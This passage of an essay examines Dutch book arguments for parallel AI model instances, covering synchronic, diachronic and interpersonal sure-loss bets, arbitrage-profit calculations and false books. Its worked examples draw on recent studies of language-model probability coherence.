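# Dutch books against parallel AI model instances: synchronic, diachronic or between separate agents

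## Betting prices, sure losses and model instances

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the bettor's own prices, that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. Philosophers have used the idea since the 1920s to argue that a person's degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability. The bettor in these arguments is nearly always one person, so there is little need to ask whose prices the bookie is exploiting. That question matters for AI language models because one trained model can hold many conversations at once and may give a different price in each.

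Suppose a bookie opens two sessions with the same model at the same time. In each, he asks for the price at which the model would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains in Paris tomorrow. The model quotes 60p in one session and 50p in the other, so he buys the bet at 50p and sells it at 60p. If it rains, he collects £1 on the bet he bought and pays £1 on the bet he sold, and if it doesn't, neither bet pays. He keeps 10p either way. A book made by buying a bet at one price and selling the same bet at a higher price is a *law-of-one-price book*.

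It is unclear whether the bookie has shown anyone to be incoherent. One session answered 60p and the other 50p. Each named one price for one bet, and there is nothing wrong with that. Both prices came from the same model, but it is far from obvious that a model has a price for rain in Paris beyond the ones given in its conversations. The two sessions may be no more incoherent than two strangers who disagree about the weather.

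### Credences and fair prices

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. An agent's *fair price* for a proposition is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true. Writers usually take the two numbers to be equal, so someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain has a fair price of 60p for a £1 bet on rain. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet with stake S costs qS, where q is the "betting quotient", and pays S if the proposition is true.

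Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* gives a small example. Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. A bookie sells Alan a £1 bet on each claim at the price that matches his credence.

| | Bet A (costs 60p) | Bet B (costs 50p) | Alan's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All whales are mammals | +40p | −50p | −10p |
| Not all whales are mammals | −60p | +50p | −10p |

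Alan pays £1.10 for the two bets. Exactly one of them pays off, so he gets £1 back and loses 10p. Yet each bet on its own is fair given his credences. His expected gain is 0.6 × 40p − 0.4 × 60p = 0 on bet A and 0.5 × 50p − 0.5 × 50p = 0 on bet B. If his two credences had summed to less than 1, the bookie would have bought both bets from him instead, which is why the definition of a fair price has to cover selling as well as buying.

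A person can lose money on a bet without being incoherent. Mahtani's Betty pays 50p for a £1 bet that a fair coin has landed heads. It has landed tails, so she loses, but she has made no mistake. Alan's trouble, by contrast, comes from his credences alone. Mahtani imagines a bookie who has a spreadsheet listing each claim the agent has a credence in, alongside that credence, and who knows nothing else. Such a bookie could use Alan's spreadsheet, but not Betty's, to write down bets that must lose.

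The spreadsheet picture also applies to the two sessions. If 60p and 50p belong on one spreadsheet, it lists two different prices for the same claim, and its owner is in at least as much trouble as Alan. If each session has its own spreadsheet, neither has anything wrong with it so far.

### De Finetti's theorem

Exactly one of a claim and its denial is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and Alan's credences don't. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) is the usual source for the general result that a finite set of prices allows no Dutch book exactly when at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Prices that meet this condition are *coherent*.

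A bookie can find a combination of bets that wins for him in every outcome if and only if no probability distribution fits the prices. The "only if" half holds because, when a distribution does fit, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under it. Any finite package of those bets then has an expected value of zero too, which would be impossible if the package lost money for the bettor in every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this half to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955, while *Dutch Books for Language Models*, by the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), credits de Finetti with both halves.

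Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of prices is. Their *arbitrage profit* is the largest profit a bookie can guarantee per unit of total stake at those prices, and it is zero if the prices are coherent. They calculate it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. In the Paris case the bookie buys one £1 bet and sells another, so his 10p profit is 5p per £1 staked. Andrews and Sarkar also warn against confusing coherence with accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but will be wrong.

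No probability distribution gives rain in Paris a probability of both 0.6 and 0.5, so the two session prices are incoherent when taken as one list. But the theorem applies to any list of numbers, whoever produced them and whenever. A bookie could even profit from Alan's price for whales on Monday and his neighbour's on Friday, if the two prices differ. What this implies about Alan or his neighbour is a separate question, and philosophers sort Dutch books by who has the prices and when.

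A *synchronic* Dutch book uses only the prices that one agent has at one time, as Alan's does. A *diachronic* Dutch book, or Dutch strategy, uses prices that one agent has at different times. An *interpersonal* Dutch book uses the prices of two or more separate agents, such as a married couple who disagree.

The diachronic Dutch book is best known as an argument for *conditionalization*, the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E. For example, someone who has not seen how a die landed gives a 4 a probability of 1/6, and a probability of 1/3 given that the number is even. If they then learn only that the number is even, their credence in a 4 should become 1/3.

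The two sessions do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Their simultaneous prices suggest a synchronic book if the sessions are one agent, but the book is interpersonal if they are two. If the bookie types his second question a few seconds after the first, he has arguably taken prices at different times, as in a diachronic book.

### Two readings of a sure loss

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility of a Dutch book only in passing, in "Truth and Probability" (1926). His subject was what he called the logic of partial belief, and he wanted to show that the laws of probability do for degrees of belief something like what ordinary logic does for plain belief. De Finetti reached a similar view by identifying degrees of belief with betting quotients. Both wanted to support what philosophers now call probabilism, the claim that degrees of belief ought to obey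 the laws of probability, but it is less clear how a lost bet is supposed to support that claim.

On one reading, the argument is a warning that anyone with incoherent credences can be made to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects strong objections to this reading. There may be no clever bookie, and if there is one, Alan can decline to bet. A muddled bookie might even take the wrong side, buying both bets from Alan for £1.10 and collecting only £1, so that Alan is certain to win 10p with the same credences. Two bets can also be acceptable separately but not together. A man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus could rationally take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both.

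The other reading treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency among the beliefs themselves. Ramsey thought that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the wording of the options, which he found absurd. *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen 1996) goes further and tries to remove preferences from the argument. If a creature with beliefs but no preferences thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, though no bookie could get it to bet. Christensen proposes that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not its owner would ever bet at them. If one set of beliefs sanctions each of several bets that together guarantee a loss, the beliefs themselves are defective.

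The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to this reading on the grounds that credences sanction bets only in combination with some way of valuing the outcomes, so Christensen has not eliminated preferences. It adds that someone can be incoherent without valuing one thing in two ways. For example, someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is less than certain of it, is incoherent by the strict standard but does not contradict himself. The second reading still seems to me the better account of what is wrong with Alan, since his credences would clash just as badly if he never placed a bet.

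The two readings give different results for the two sessions. If one company runs both sessions and settles both accounts, it loses 10p however many agents were involved. The bus-fare objection is also somewhat weaker for the individual trades, because Alan could compare both bets and turn down the second, whereas neither session can see the other's bet. On the inconsistency reading, the number of agents is decisive, because Christensen's argument needs a single set of beliefs that sanctions both prices. The philosopher Brad Armendt, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, describes the fault as "divided-mind" inconsistency, which means giving conflicting evaluations to the same option. Two prices for one bet on rain would be a very clear example, provided both prices came from one mind.

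### How one model comes to quote two prices

A *model* here means a trained network whose weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* describes how such a network responds to a question. The network takes in a string of text, the *context*, and computes a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "long explanations of AI are", it might assign 0.4 to "dull" and 0.3 each to "fascinating" and "irrelevant". The system then either takes the most likely token, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or samples, which means drawing a token at random with the odds weighted by the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation for the next one. In a long conversation, the network processes the entire conversation again at every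 turn.

When a model answers "0.6", the probability of rain it states is therefore different from the probability that the network gave to those characters as the next piece of text. Goldstein argues from this difference that language models are unavoidably incoherent. A price that a model quotes for rain is the first kind of probability, and the second kind only determines how often the model quotes that price.

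This process does not change the weights, so an operator can run many *instances*, or copies, of one model at the same time, each working from its own context. A *session* is one conversation with one instance, and nothing carries over from one session to the next unless the operator adds a memory feature. Two instances share all their weights, but neither receives the text of the other's conversation, so the instance that answers 50p has no access to the other's answer of 60p.

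Andrews and Sarkar chose this arrangement for their baseline test, putting every question to an independent session with no access to the other questions or answers, because that is how questions arrive from different users. With GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model they studied most closely, 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions of the same question. So a bookie who pastes the same words into two sessions of that model will usually get the same price and no profit. He has a better chance if the surrounding text varies. When the researchers added a stray remark to the questions, such as that the person asking had had coffee that morning, the arbitrage profit went up in most cases. The profit depends only on the prices, so the remarks must have changed some of them. The opening case, with 60p in one session and 50p in another, is therefore invented but plausible.

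This leaves open which thing has the betting prices. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) lists four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a "thread" that follows a conversation from machine to machine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the abstract model and the hardware in favour of a virtual entity tied to the conversation, to which he is willing to ascribe "quasi-beliefs". Goldstein draws a similar line between "the agent of the model" and "the agent of the context", and thinks the second may avoid the incoherence he finds when comparing separate instances. Andrews and Sarkar are more cautious, treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match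 anything worth calling its beliefs.

Congdon thinks the search for where the interlocutor physically resides reaches a dead end. Perhaps it does as metaphysics, but in the bookie's case the choice of candidate has a practical use because it determines which prices go on the same spreadsheet.

### The order of a diagnosis

The first step is to write out the trades and check that the bettor loses in every outcome, because a set of bets that might win is just a gamble. The second is to check whether the bookie would still have profited if he had made the trades in another order or all at once. Both checks should come before deciding which prices have to agree with each other, and so whether to treat the model, the instance or the group of instances as the bettor.

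Even prices that should generally agree may differ for a good reason. One session might have had tomorrow's forecast in its context while the other did not, so the next step is to check what information each instance had and whether the bookie knew something that neither of them did. If the instances had the same information, the next question is why their prices differed, since an unlucky random draw and a sensitivity to stray remarks about coffee are different faults with different remedies. The size of the mismatch comes last, because the size of a sure loss is hard to interpret until one knows whose loss it is.

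## Writing out the trades and checking that the loss is certain

A bookie who claims to have made a Dutch book should be able to set it out as a table of trades, with one bet per row. Each row lists the instance that took the bet, the proposition, the price, whether the bookie bought or sold, and the stake, which is the sum the bet pays if the proposition is true. The remaining columns, one for each possible outcome, show what the bookie gains or loses on that bet. If every outcome column adds up to a profit for the bookie, the other side is certain to lose.

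### Two instances and one proposition

In the simplest case, instance 1 prices a proposition A at 0.60 and instance 2 prices it at 0.45. The bookie sells a £1 bet on A to instance 1 and buys the same bet from instance 2.

| Instance | Proposition | Price | Bookie's side | Stake | A true | A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | sells | 1 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 2 | A | 0.45 | buys | 1 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
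| Total | | | | 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

As in the Paris case, the two payouts cancel and the bookie keeps the difference between the prices. Neither instance is certain to lose on its own, because instance 1 gains 0.40 if A is true and instance 2 gains 0.45 if A is false. The certain loss of 0.15 appears only in the table's total for both accounts.

The column for the bookie's side needs care, because writers tabulate different people's payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the payoffs of the person with the incoherent prices, while Andrews and Sarkar give the profit of whoever bets against that person. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use "bookie" for the person who quotes the incoherent prices and loses.

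*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looks for Dutch books in language models' forecasts, and its appendix contains an error of this kind. In its recipe for two wordings of one question at different prices, the model buys the cheaper bet and sells the more expensive one. By the paper's own payoff formula, the model is then certain to gain. Swapping the sides produces the sure loss, so the error doesn't affect the test, but a bookie who followed the recipe would lose money on every pair.

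The column totals don't have to be equal. In separate chats, Filbry and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro whether Nvidia's stock would close below $150 on any day in 2026, and whether it would close below $140. The model gave probabilities of 80% for the first and 90% for the second, although any close below $140 is also a close below $150. The bookie buys the $150 bet and sells the $140 bet.

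| Chat | Proposition | Price | Bookie's side | Stake | Lowest close under $140 | Lowest close from $140 to under $150 | No close under $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below $150 | 0.80 | buys | 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| 2 | Below $140 | 0.90 | sells | 1 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Total | | | | 2 | +0.10 | +1.10 | +0.10 |

The bookie would gain much more in the middle outcome, but is guaranteed only the lowest total, 0.10. The table has no column for a close below $140 but not below $150, because such a close is impossible. If it were possible, the loss would not be certain.

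### Why the unit has to be stated

The bookie makes 0.15 from the first table. With £100 bets at the same prices he would make £15, so his profit depends on the size of the bets as well as the prices. To compare one set of prices with another, we have to divide the profit by some measure of bet size. The total stake in the first table is 2, so the profit is 0.075 per unit of total stake.

Other divisors are just as legitimate and give different rates. Schervish and colleagues consider someone who will pay 0.6 for a bet on A and 0.6 for a bet on not-A. Dividing the loss by the sum of the stakes gives a rate of 0.1, while dividing by the larger stake gives 0.2. They also consider dividing by an *escrow*, the money that one side would have to set aside to cover its worst result on each bet. The loss of 0.15 in the first table therefore has at least four possible rates.

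| Divisor | Size | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the stakes | 2.00 | 0.075 |
| Largest single stake | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| Instances' escrow (0.60 + 0.55) | 1.15 | 0.130 |
| Bookie's escrow (0.40 + 0.45) | 0.85 | 0.176 |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses another unit, the largest fraction of a bettor's initial wealth that a bookie can take for certain when liability is limited. The formula, worked out for a diachronic book, is D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, or the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For prices of 0.60 and 0.45 on one proposition, D is 0.15 and the fraction is 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13, which matches the figure for the instances' escrow.

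These units are easy to mix up. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, defines a model's exploitability with the total stake capped at 1. In its experiments, the profit from two prices for one proposition is therefore half the gap between them. But one of its theorems gives the profit as the whole gap, twice what the definition allows.

### The general test

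One can find the right stakes for two or three bets by eye, but a longer list of prices needs a method. Andrews and Sarkar first divide the possibilities into *atoms*, the finest outcomes that the events on the list can distinguish. They then write an *incidence matrix* M, with a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it does not.

Let pᵢ be the model's price for event i and bᵢ the stake the bookie buys on it, with a negative stake meaning that he sells. His gain on that bet in atom j is bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is the best worst case he can arrange:

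maximise over b the smallest column total, minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the cap on total stake, he could multiply any guaranteed profit without limit. The linear program adds a variable t for the guaranteed profit, requires every column total to be at least t, and maximizes t. In the two-instance case, both rows of M are (1, 0) because both bets are on A. The best stakes are −½ at 0.60 and +½ at 0.45, which give a profit of 0.075 in both columns.

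Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with forecasts of a stock's next-day return. They write z for the return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so the prices of the two narrow bets should add up to 0.8167. They add up to only 0.7833, so the bookie buys the narrow bets and sells the wide one.

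| Event | Price | Bookie's side | Stake | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | z elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0.4000 | buys | 1 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| 0 ≤ z < 1 | 0.3833 | buys | 1 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| −1 ≤ z < 1 | 0.8167 | sells | 1 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | | | 3 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The stakes add up to 3, so the cap requires a third of a unit on each bet, and the profit is about 0.0111 per unit of total stake.

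The arbitrage profit also measures how far the prices are from coherence. Every linear program has a mirror-image problem, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the smallest d such that moving each price by no more than d can make the whole list coherent. In the stock example, raising both narrow prices and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 each closes the gap of 0.0334. In the two-instance case, each price moves by 0.075 and they meet at 0.525.

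To see why the two problems have the same answer, imagine that an opponent picks the outcome after seeing the bookie's stakes. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over the atoms instead, with the bookie receiving his expected profit, changes nothing, because an average of the column totals cannot be lower than the lowest total. By a minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the opponent chooses first. The bookie then does best to put his whole unit on the bet whose price is furthest from its probability, and his expected profit equals that gap. The opponent will therefore choose the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

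This reading of the number depends on how the stakes are capped. If each stake is capped separately, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest possible *sum* of price changes. This result is from De Bona and Finger (2015) and also appears in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026). For the three stock prices, with each stake capped at 1, the guaranteed profit would be 0.0334.

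Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the list can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. For example, if a third instance priced A at 0.50, the profit would stay at 0.075, because only the highest and lowest prices matter when every bet is on the same proposition. A third price of 0.40 would raise the profit to 0.10.

### No entry for who or when

The program has two inputs, the matrix M and the list of prices p. It doesn't use the instance column in the table of trades, so prices of 0.60 and 0.45 give a profit of 0.075 whichever instance quotes them and whenever it does so. The order of the rows doesn't affect the result either. Schervish and colleagues likewise require any acceptable divisor to be the same regardless of the order in which the bets are written.

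Filbry and colleagues apply the same payoff formula to prices from separate chats and from a single chat, changing only how they collect the prices. They treat the separate chats as a test of whether a model's answers across independent conversations fit one probability distribution, and the single chat as a test of the weaker hypothesis that the model stays coherent within one context.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes the check as a test of assessments "attributed to a single agent", and advises giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions. He thinks it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles ought to agree. The analyst has to decide whose prices belong together before running the program, and the program cannot confirm or correct that decision. A positive result establishes that the prices jointly guarantee a loss,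 but not whether the book is synchronic, diachronic or interpersonal. The instance column is still worth keeping, along with the time each instance gave its price, because the later steps of the diagnosis need both.

### False Dutch books

A table can also show a certain loss where there is none. The most likely cause is a pair of questions that look equivalent but differ in meaning. For example, Filbry and colleagues treat asking whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots as equivalent to asking whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without ever striking it down.

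Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down. A bookie who sold the first bet and bought the second would expect a certain profit of 0.10. But if a court temporarily suspended the restrictions and none struck them down, he would pay out on the first bet, collect nothing on the second, and lose 0.90. Adding a column for that outcome to the table makes the error visible. Gemini-2.5-Pro's prices of 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down would still guarantee the model a loss if striking a rule down always involves blocking it.

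Andrews holds that incoherence across genuine paraphrases of one problem does count against a model. He suggests specifying the formal problem first and writing the paraphrases afterwards, which makes it easier to check that bets on them would pay out in the same circumstances.

Dragonevskiy made false books as decoys for training an automated trader. One kind pairs a claim with "it is not the case that" followed by an unrelated claim. If a model prices both at 0.6, the pair resembles Alan's prices for the two claims about whales, but both claims could be true, and a bookie who had sold both bets would then take in 1.2 and pay out 2. The trader, which was given only the prices and surface features such as negation words, learned to put about 75% of its budget on the genuine books, up from about half. Surface features evidently help, but confirming that a loss is certain still requires listing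 the outcomes.

The price column may list a price at which no instance would trade. Andrews and Sarkar note that the forecasts they study are not tradable, so their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. Such forecasts can support an argument about inconsistent beliefs but not a claim that somebody lost money, since a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, means a loss if the parties actually place and settle the bets. A stated probability may not even predict what a model would choose. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. The obvious check is to offer the instance the bet at its stated price in the same session and see whether it accepts.

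Reading the raw answers also helps, because the recorded price may not be the one the model gave. Dragonevskiy took prices from the probabilities that models assigned to the first token of an answer. In one Russian question format, the letter for an answer option clashed with the first token of the word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run.

Another false book comes from assuming that an instance will both buy and sell at the probability it reports. The two-instance book requires instance 1 to buy at 0.60 and instance 2 to sell at 0.45. Suppose instead that instance 1 would buy at 0.50 at most and sell at 0.70 at least, while instance 2 would buy at 0.35 at most and sell at 0.55 at least. If each reports the middle of its range as its probability, the reports are still 0.60 and 0.45. But the bookie would have to buy from instance 2 at 0.55 or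 more and sell to instance 1 at 0.50 or less, so he would lose at least 0.05 on each pair of trades.

For a single proposition, a sure loss requires somebody's buying price to be higher than somebody's selling price. The general rule, which Dragonevskiy takes from the statistician Peter Walley, is that ranges between buying and selling prices avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits inside all of them. Here any price from 0.50 to 0.55 fits, so there is no sure loss. Asking each instance for both a buying and a selling price shows whether a sure loss is possible.

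Sometimes the loss is only probable, perhaps because the bookie chose the wrong stakes. If he sells a £1 bet to instance 1 and buys a £1.50 bet from instance 2, he gains £0.425 if A is true but loses £0.075 if A is false. These two bets are therefore not a Dutch book, although the same prices allow one with different stakes.

He may also have left out an outcome that seemed too unlikely to matter. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a day several years away, they told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed. A delisted stock has no return to fall inside or outside a range, so without that instruction the table would have needed another column. If a loss is only probable, there is some outcome in which the bookie doesn't profit, but the table shows this only if it has a column for that outcome.

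Rounding coherent beliefs can produce a small Dutch book. By the dual, the arbitrage profit cannot exceed the most that rounding can move any one price, which is 0.00005 for four decimal places, 0.005 for whole percentages and 0.025 for multiples of 5%.

Filbry and colleagues count every violation, however slight, reasoning that a bookie can always multiply the stakes. In one of their examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro gives 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a candidate who is not a Democrat. The arbitrage profit is 0.025, which rounding to the nearest 5% could produce from beliefs of 47.5% and 52.5%. It is hard to know whether the model was rounding so coarsely, since it answered other questions with 3% and 88%. The two-instance book's profit of 0.075 is too large to explain this way. If an instance really will trade at its rounded price, the bookie still profits,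 but that profit is poor evidence that the beliefs behind the prices were incoherent.

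## Testing whether the order of the trades matters

A bookie could place the bets in any of the tables so far in any order. Some other Dutch books require the bookie to make a few trades, wait until the bettor learns something, and then trade again at the new prices. The difference matters for language models because two sessions a week apart look like the before and after of such a wait, even if nothing relevant has changed between them.

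### A book against breaking conditionalization

David Lewis devised the standard diachronic Dutch book, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. It works against an agent that plans to depart from conditionalization. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E. If it learns E, it should price A at 0.80, but it will price A at 0.60.

The bookie first sells the agent a *called-off bet* on A. It costs 0.80 and pays 1 if A is true, but if E is false the bookie cancels the bet and refunds the price. Easwaran and Stern show in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* how to build such a bet from two ordinary ones. Here the agent buys a bet that pays 1 if A and E are both true, and sells a bet that pays 0.80 if E is true. Each has a fair price of 0.40, so no money changes hands at the start. If E is false, neither bet pays. If E is true, the agent pays 0.80 and receives 1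 only if A is also true, the same net result as the called-off bet.

The bookie also sells the agent a side bet for 0.10 that pays 0.20 if E is true. If the agent then learns E, the bookie buys a bet on A at the agent's new price of 0.60. If E turns out to be false, he makes no further trade. The table shows his gains.

| When | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | E and A | E, not A | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
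| Before | 1 if A, called off if not E | 0.80 | sells | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Before | 0.20 if E | 0.10 | sells | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| After, only if E | 1 if A | 0.60 | buys | +0.40 | −0.60 | no bet |
| Total | | | | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bookie profits mainly by selling A at 0.80 and buying it back at 0.60, which earns 0.20 if E is true and nothing if E is false. The side bet makes the gain the same whether or not E is true. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general formula for the sure loss, which is the gap between the required price and the actual one, multiplied by the earlier probability of E. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the agent's later price were too high instead of too low, the bookie would buy the called-off bet first and sell A later, and would still sell the side bet.

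### A book against distrusting one's later opinions

Bas van Fraassen used the same construction in 1984 to defend a principle he called *Reflection*, which requires an agent's credence in A, given that it will later have credence r in A, to be r. In the strategy against people who break this rule, a fact about the agent's own later credence replaces E.

Christensen (1991) examines this argument critically in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, and Mahtani gives a worked example. Delia has a credence of 0.7 in H, the claim that kebabs are healthy. Let F be the claim that her credence in H will be 0.9 by 10pm, perhaps because she has got drunk. She now has a credence of 0.2 in F, but her credence in H given F is still 0.7, so she violates Reflection. The bookie makes two trades with her at the start of the evening and a third at 10pm if F is true. The table again shows his gains.

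| When | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | F and H | F, not H | Not F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of evening | 0.20 if F | 0.04 | sells | −0.16 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| Start of evening | 1 if H, called off if not F | 0.70 | buys | +0.30 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 10pm, only if F | 1 if H | 0.90 | sells | −0.10 | +0.90 | no bet |
| Total | | | | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Skyrms's formula gives the same answer. The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

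Yet it can be sensible to violate Reflection. In a case of Christensen's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man has just taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He would be foolish to think now that, if he comes to believe he can fly, he probably can. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes a gambler who declines to bet on a coin toss because the bookie pays $1 for a correct call and takes $2 for a wrong one. A harmless drug would make the gambler certain of one result, though no one can tell in advance which. If he obeyed Reflection, he would expect that certainty to be correct, and would take the drug in order to bet.

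Philosophers disagree about whether rejecting the Reflection book means rejecting the conditionalization book too. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" meant to dismiss the Reflection book and keep the conditionalization book. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) rejects the test as too demanding and concludes that we should reject all Dutch books of this type, including Lewis's. Mahtani later suggested counting a book only if it loses money under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the bets. The Reflection book fails that standard, and the status of the conditionalization book remains open. So a table with a pause between bets, even a correct one, is weaker evidence of a fault than Alan's table about whales.

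### What the strategies take for granted

Both strategies require the early bets to stay in force. If the agent could cancel them after learning E, the bookie would have no earlier bets to offset his later purchase. A contract keeps the bets in force between people, but between sessions of a model, somebody outside the sessions, such as the operator, has to keep the account open and pay what it owes.

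They also assume that the early and late prices belong to the same agent, which is a serious assumption even for people. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging rationality, two stages of one person's life are related in much the same way as two different people. Christensen had already pointed out that a bookie can take a sure profit from a husband and wife who disagree about the chance of rain, and nobody thinks that they must therefore agree.

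The third assumption is that the bookie knows the gap in advance, which he needs to set the size of the side bet. If he expects a later price of 0.60 and the agent's price is 0.70, his profit when E is true falls to nothing. If the agent conditionalizes after all and prices A at 0.80, he loses 0.10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen himself pointed out that the bookie can guarantee a profit only from someone already committed to a particular wrong response, not from someone who merely ends up with the wrong credence. The encyclopedia concludes that the argument counts against adopting a deviant rule in advance, a weaker claim than that everyone must conditionalize.

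A person's future response to E is usually hard to predict, but a model with fixed weights comes close to having a built-in rule for responding to it. The bookie can open a spare session, enter the same conversation with E added, and note the price the model gives. Under greedy selection, the later session should give the same price. Under sampling, he can repeat the question to see how widely the answers vary, then fit the side bet to the smallest gap he found. This reduces his profit, and the later session may still produce a price he hasn't seen.

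A sure loss doesn't show that an agent is irrational if the bookie could foresee how the agent's opinion would change. Christensen imagined such a "prescient bookie", and Mahtani works through an example. An agent starts the morning with a credence of 0.50 that the cricket will be cancelled, and raises it to 0.75 by lunchtime, after storm clouds have gathered. A bookie who foresaw the change could buy a bet on cancellation from the agent at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.75, gaining 0.25 whether or not the cricket was cancelled. If this showed that the agent was irrational, nobody could ever change their mind rationally, which is absurd.

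Mahtani's remedy is to let the bookie see the agent's credences only in real time. He may refresh the spreadsheet whenever he likes but cannot see tomorrow's version, so at breakfast he doesn't know whether to buy or sell. If he had bought at 0.50 and the agent's credence had fallen to 0.25 when the sky cleared, he would have been selling back at a loss. Lewis's bookie needs less foresight. He has to know what the agent will do if E is true, but not whether E is true, and he can learn the first from spare sessions.

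The bookie must still wait to learn the later price. In van Fraassen's strategy, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes it, the bookie makes a second offer only if the agent's new credence is the one he planned for.

### Whether the bettor has to remember

A session normally starts with none of the earlier conversation in its context, so it matters whether these strategies also assume memory. *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott 1991) provides a useful test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman had spaghetti for dinner last night and has a credence of 0.99 that she did. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this dinner. Her credence that she had spaghetti on that date will then probably be 0.1, so she violates Reflection, but quite reasonably.

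To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she is sure that her later credence will be 0.1. The bookie sells her a bet on spaghetti today for 0.99 and buys it back next year for 0.10, making 0.89 whatever she ate. Her forgetting doesn't prevent the second trade, and it is why she will accept such a low price. The strategy needs a record of the first bet, but she doesn't have to keep it herself.

Christopher Hitchcock argues that this book gives the woman no reason to obey Reflection, because the bookie profits from having kept information that she has lost. If she remembered the first bet, she could work out from it what she used to believe about her dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an inconsistency in someone's beliefs doesn't depend on what anyone else knows. It adds that Hitchcock's reply doesn't cover the man who thinks he can fly, whose memory is fine.

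The objection has some force against Hitchcock's general principle, but his diagnosis of the forgetting case seems right. Each of the woman's two credences fits the evidence she has at the time. The same is true of most pairs of separate sessions. If Monday's session contained a long discussion of A and Friday's began with an empty context, the two prices may differ because Friday's instance has less evidence about A.

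Conditionalization doesn't apply to that pair, because it requires the agent to keep its earlier evidence. A new session that opens with E has gained E but lost the evidence from the first conversation. To test conditionalization, the bookie would have to copy the whole first conversation into the second session and add only E.

### Seeing the second offer coming

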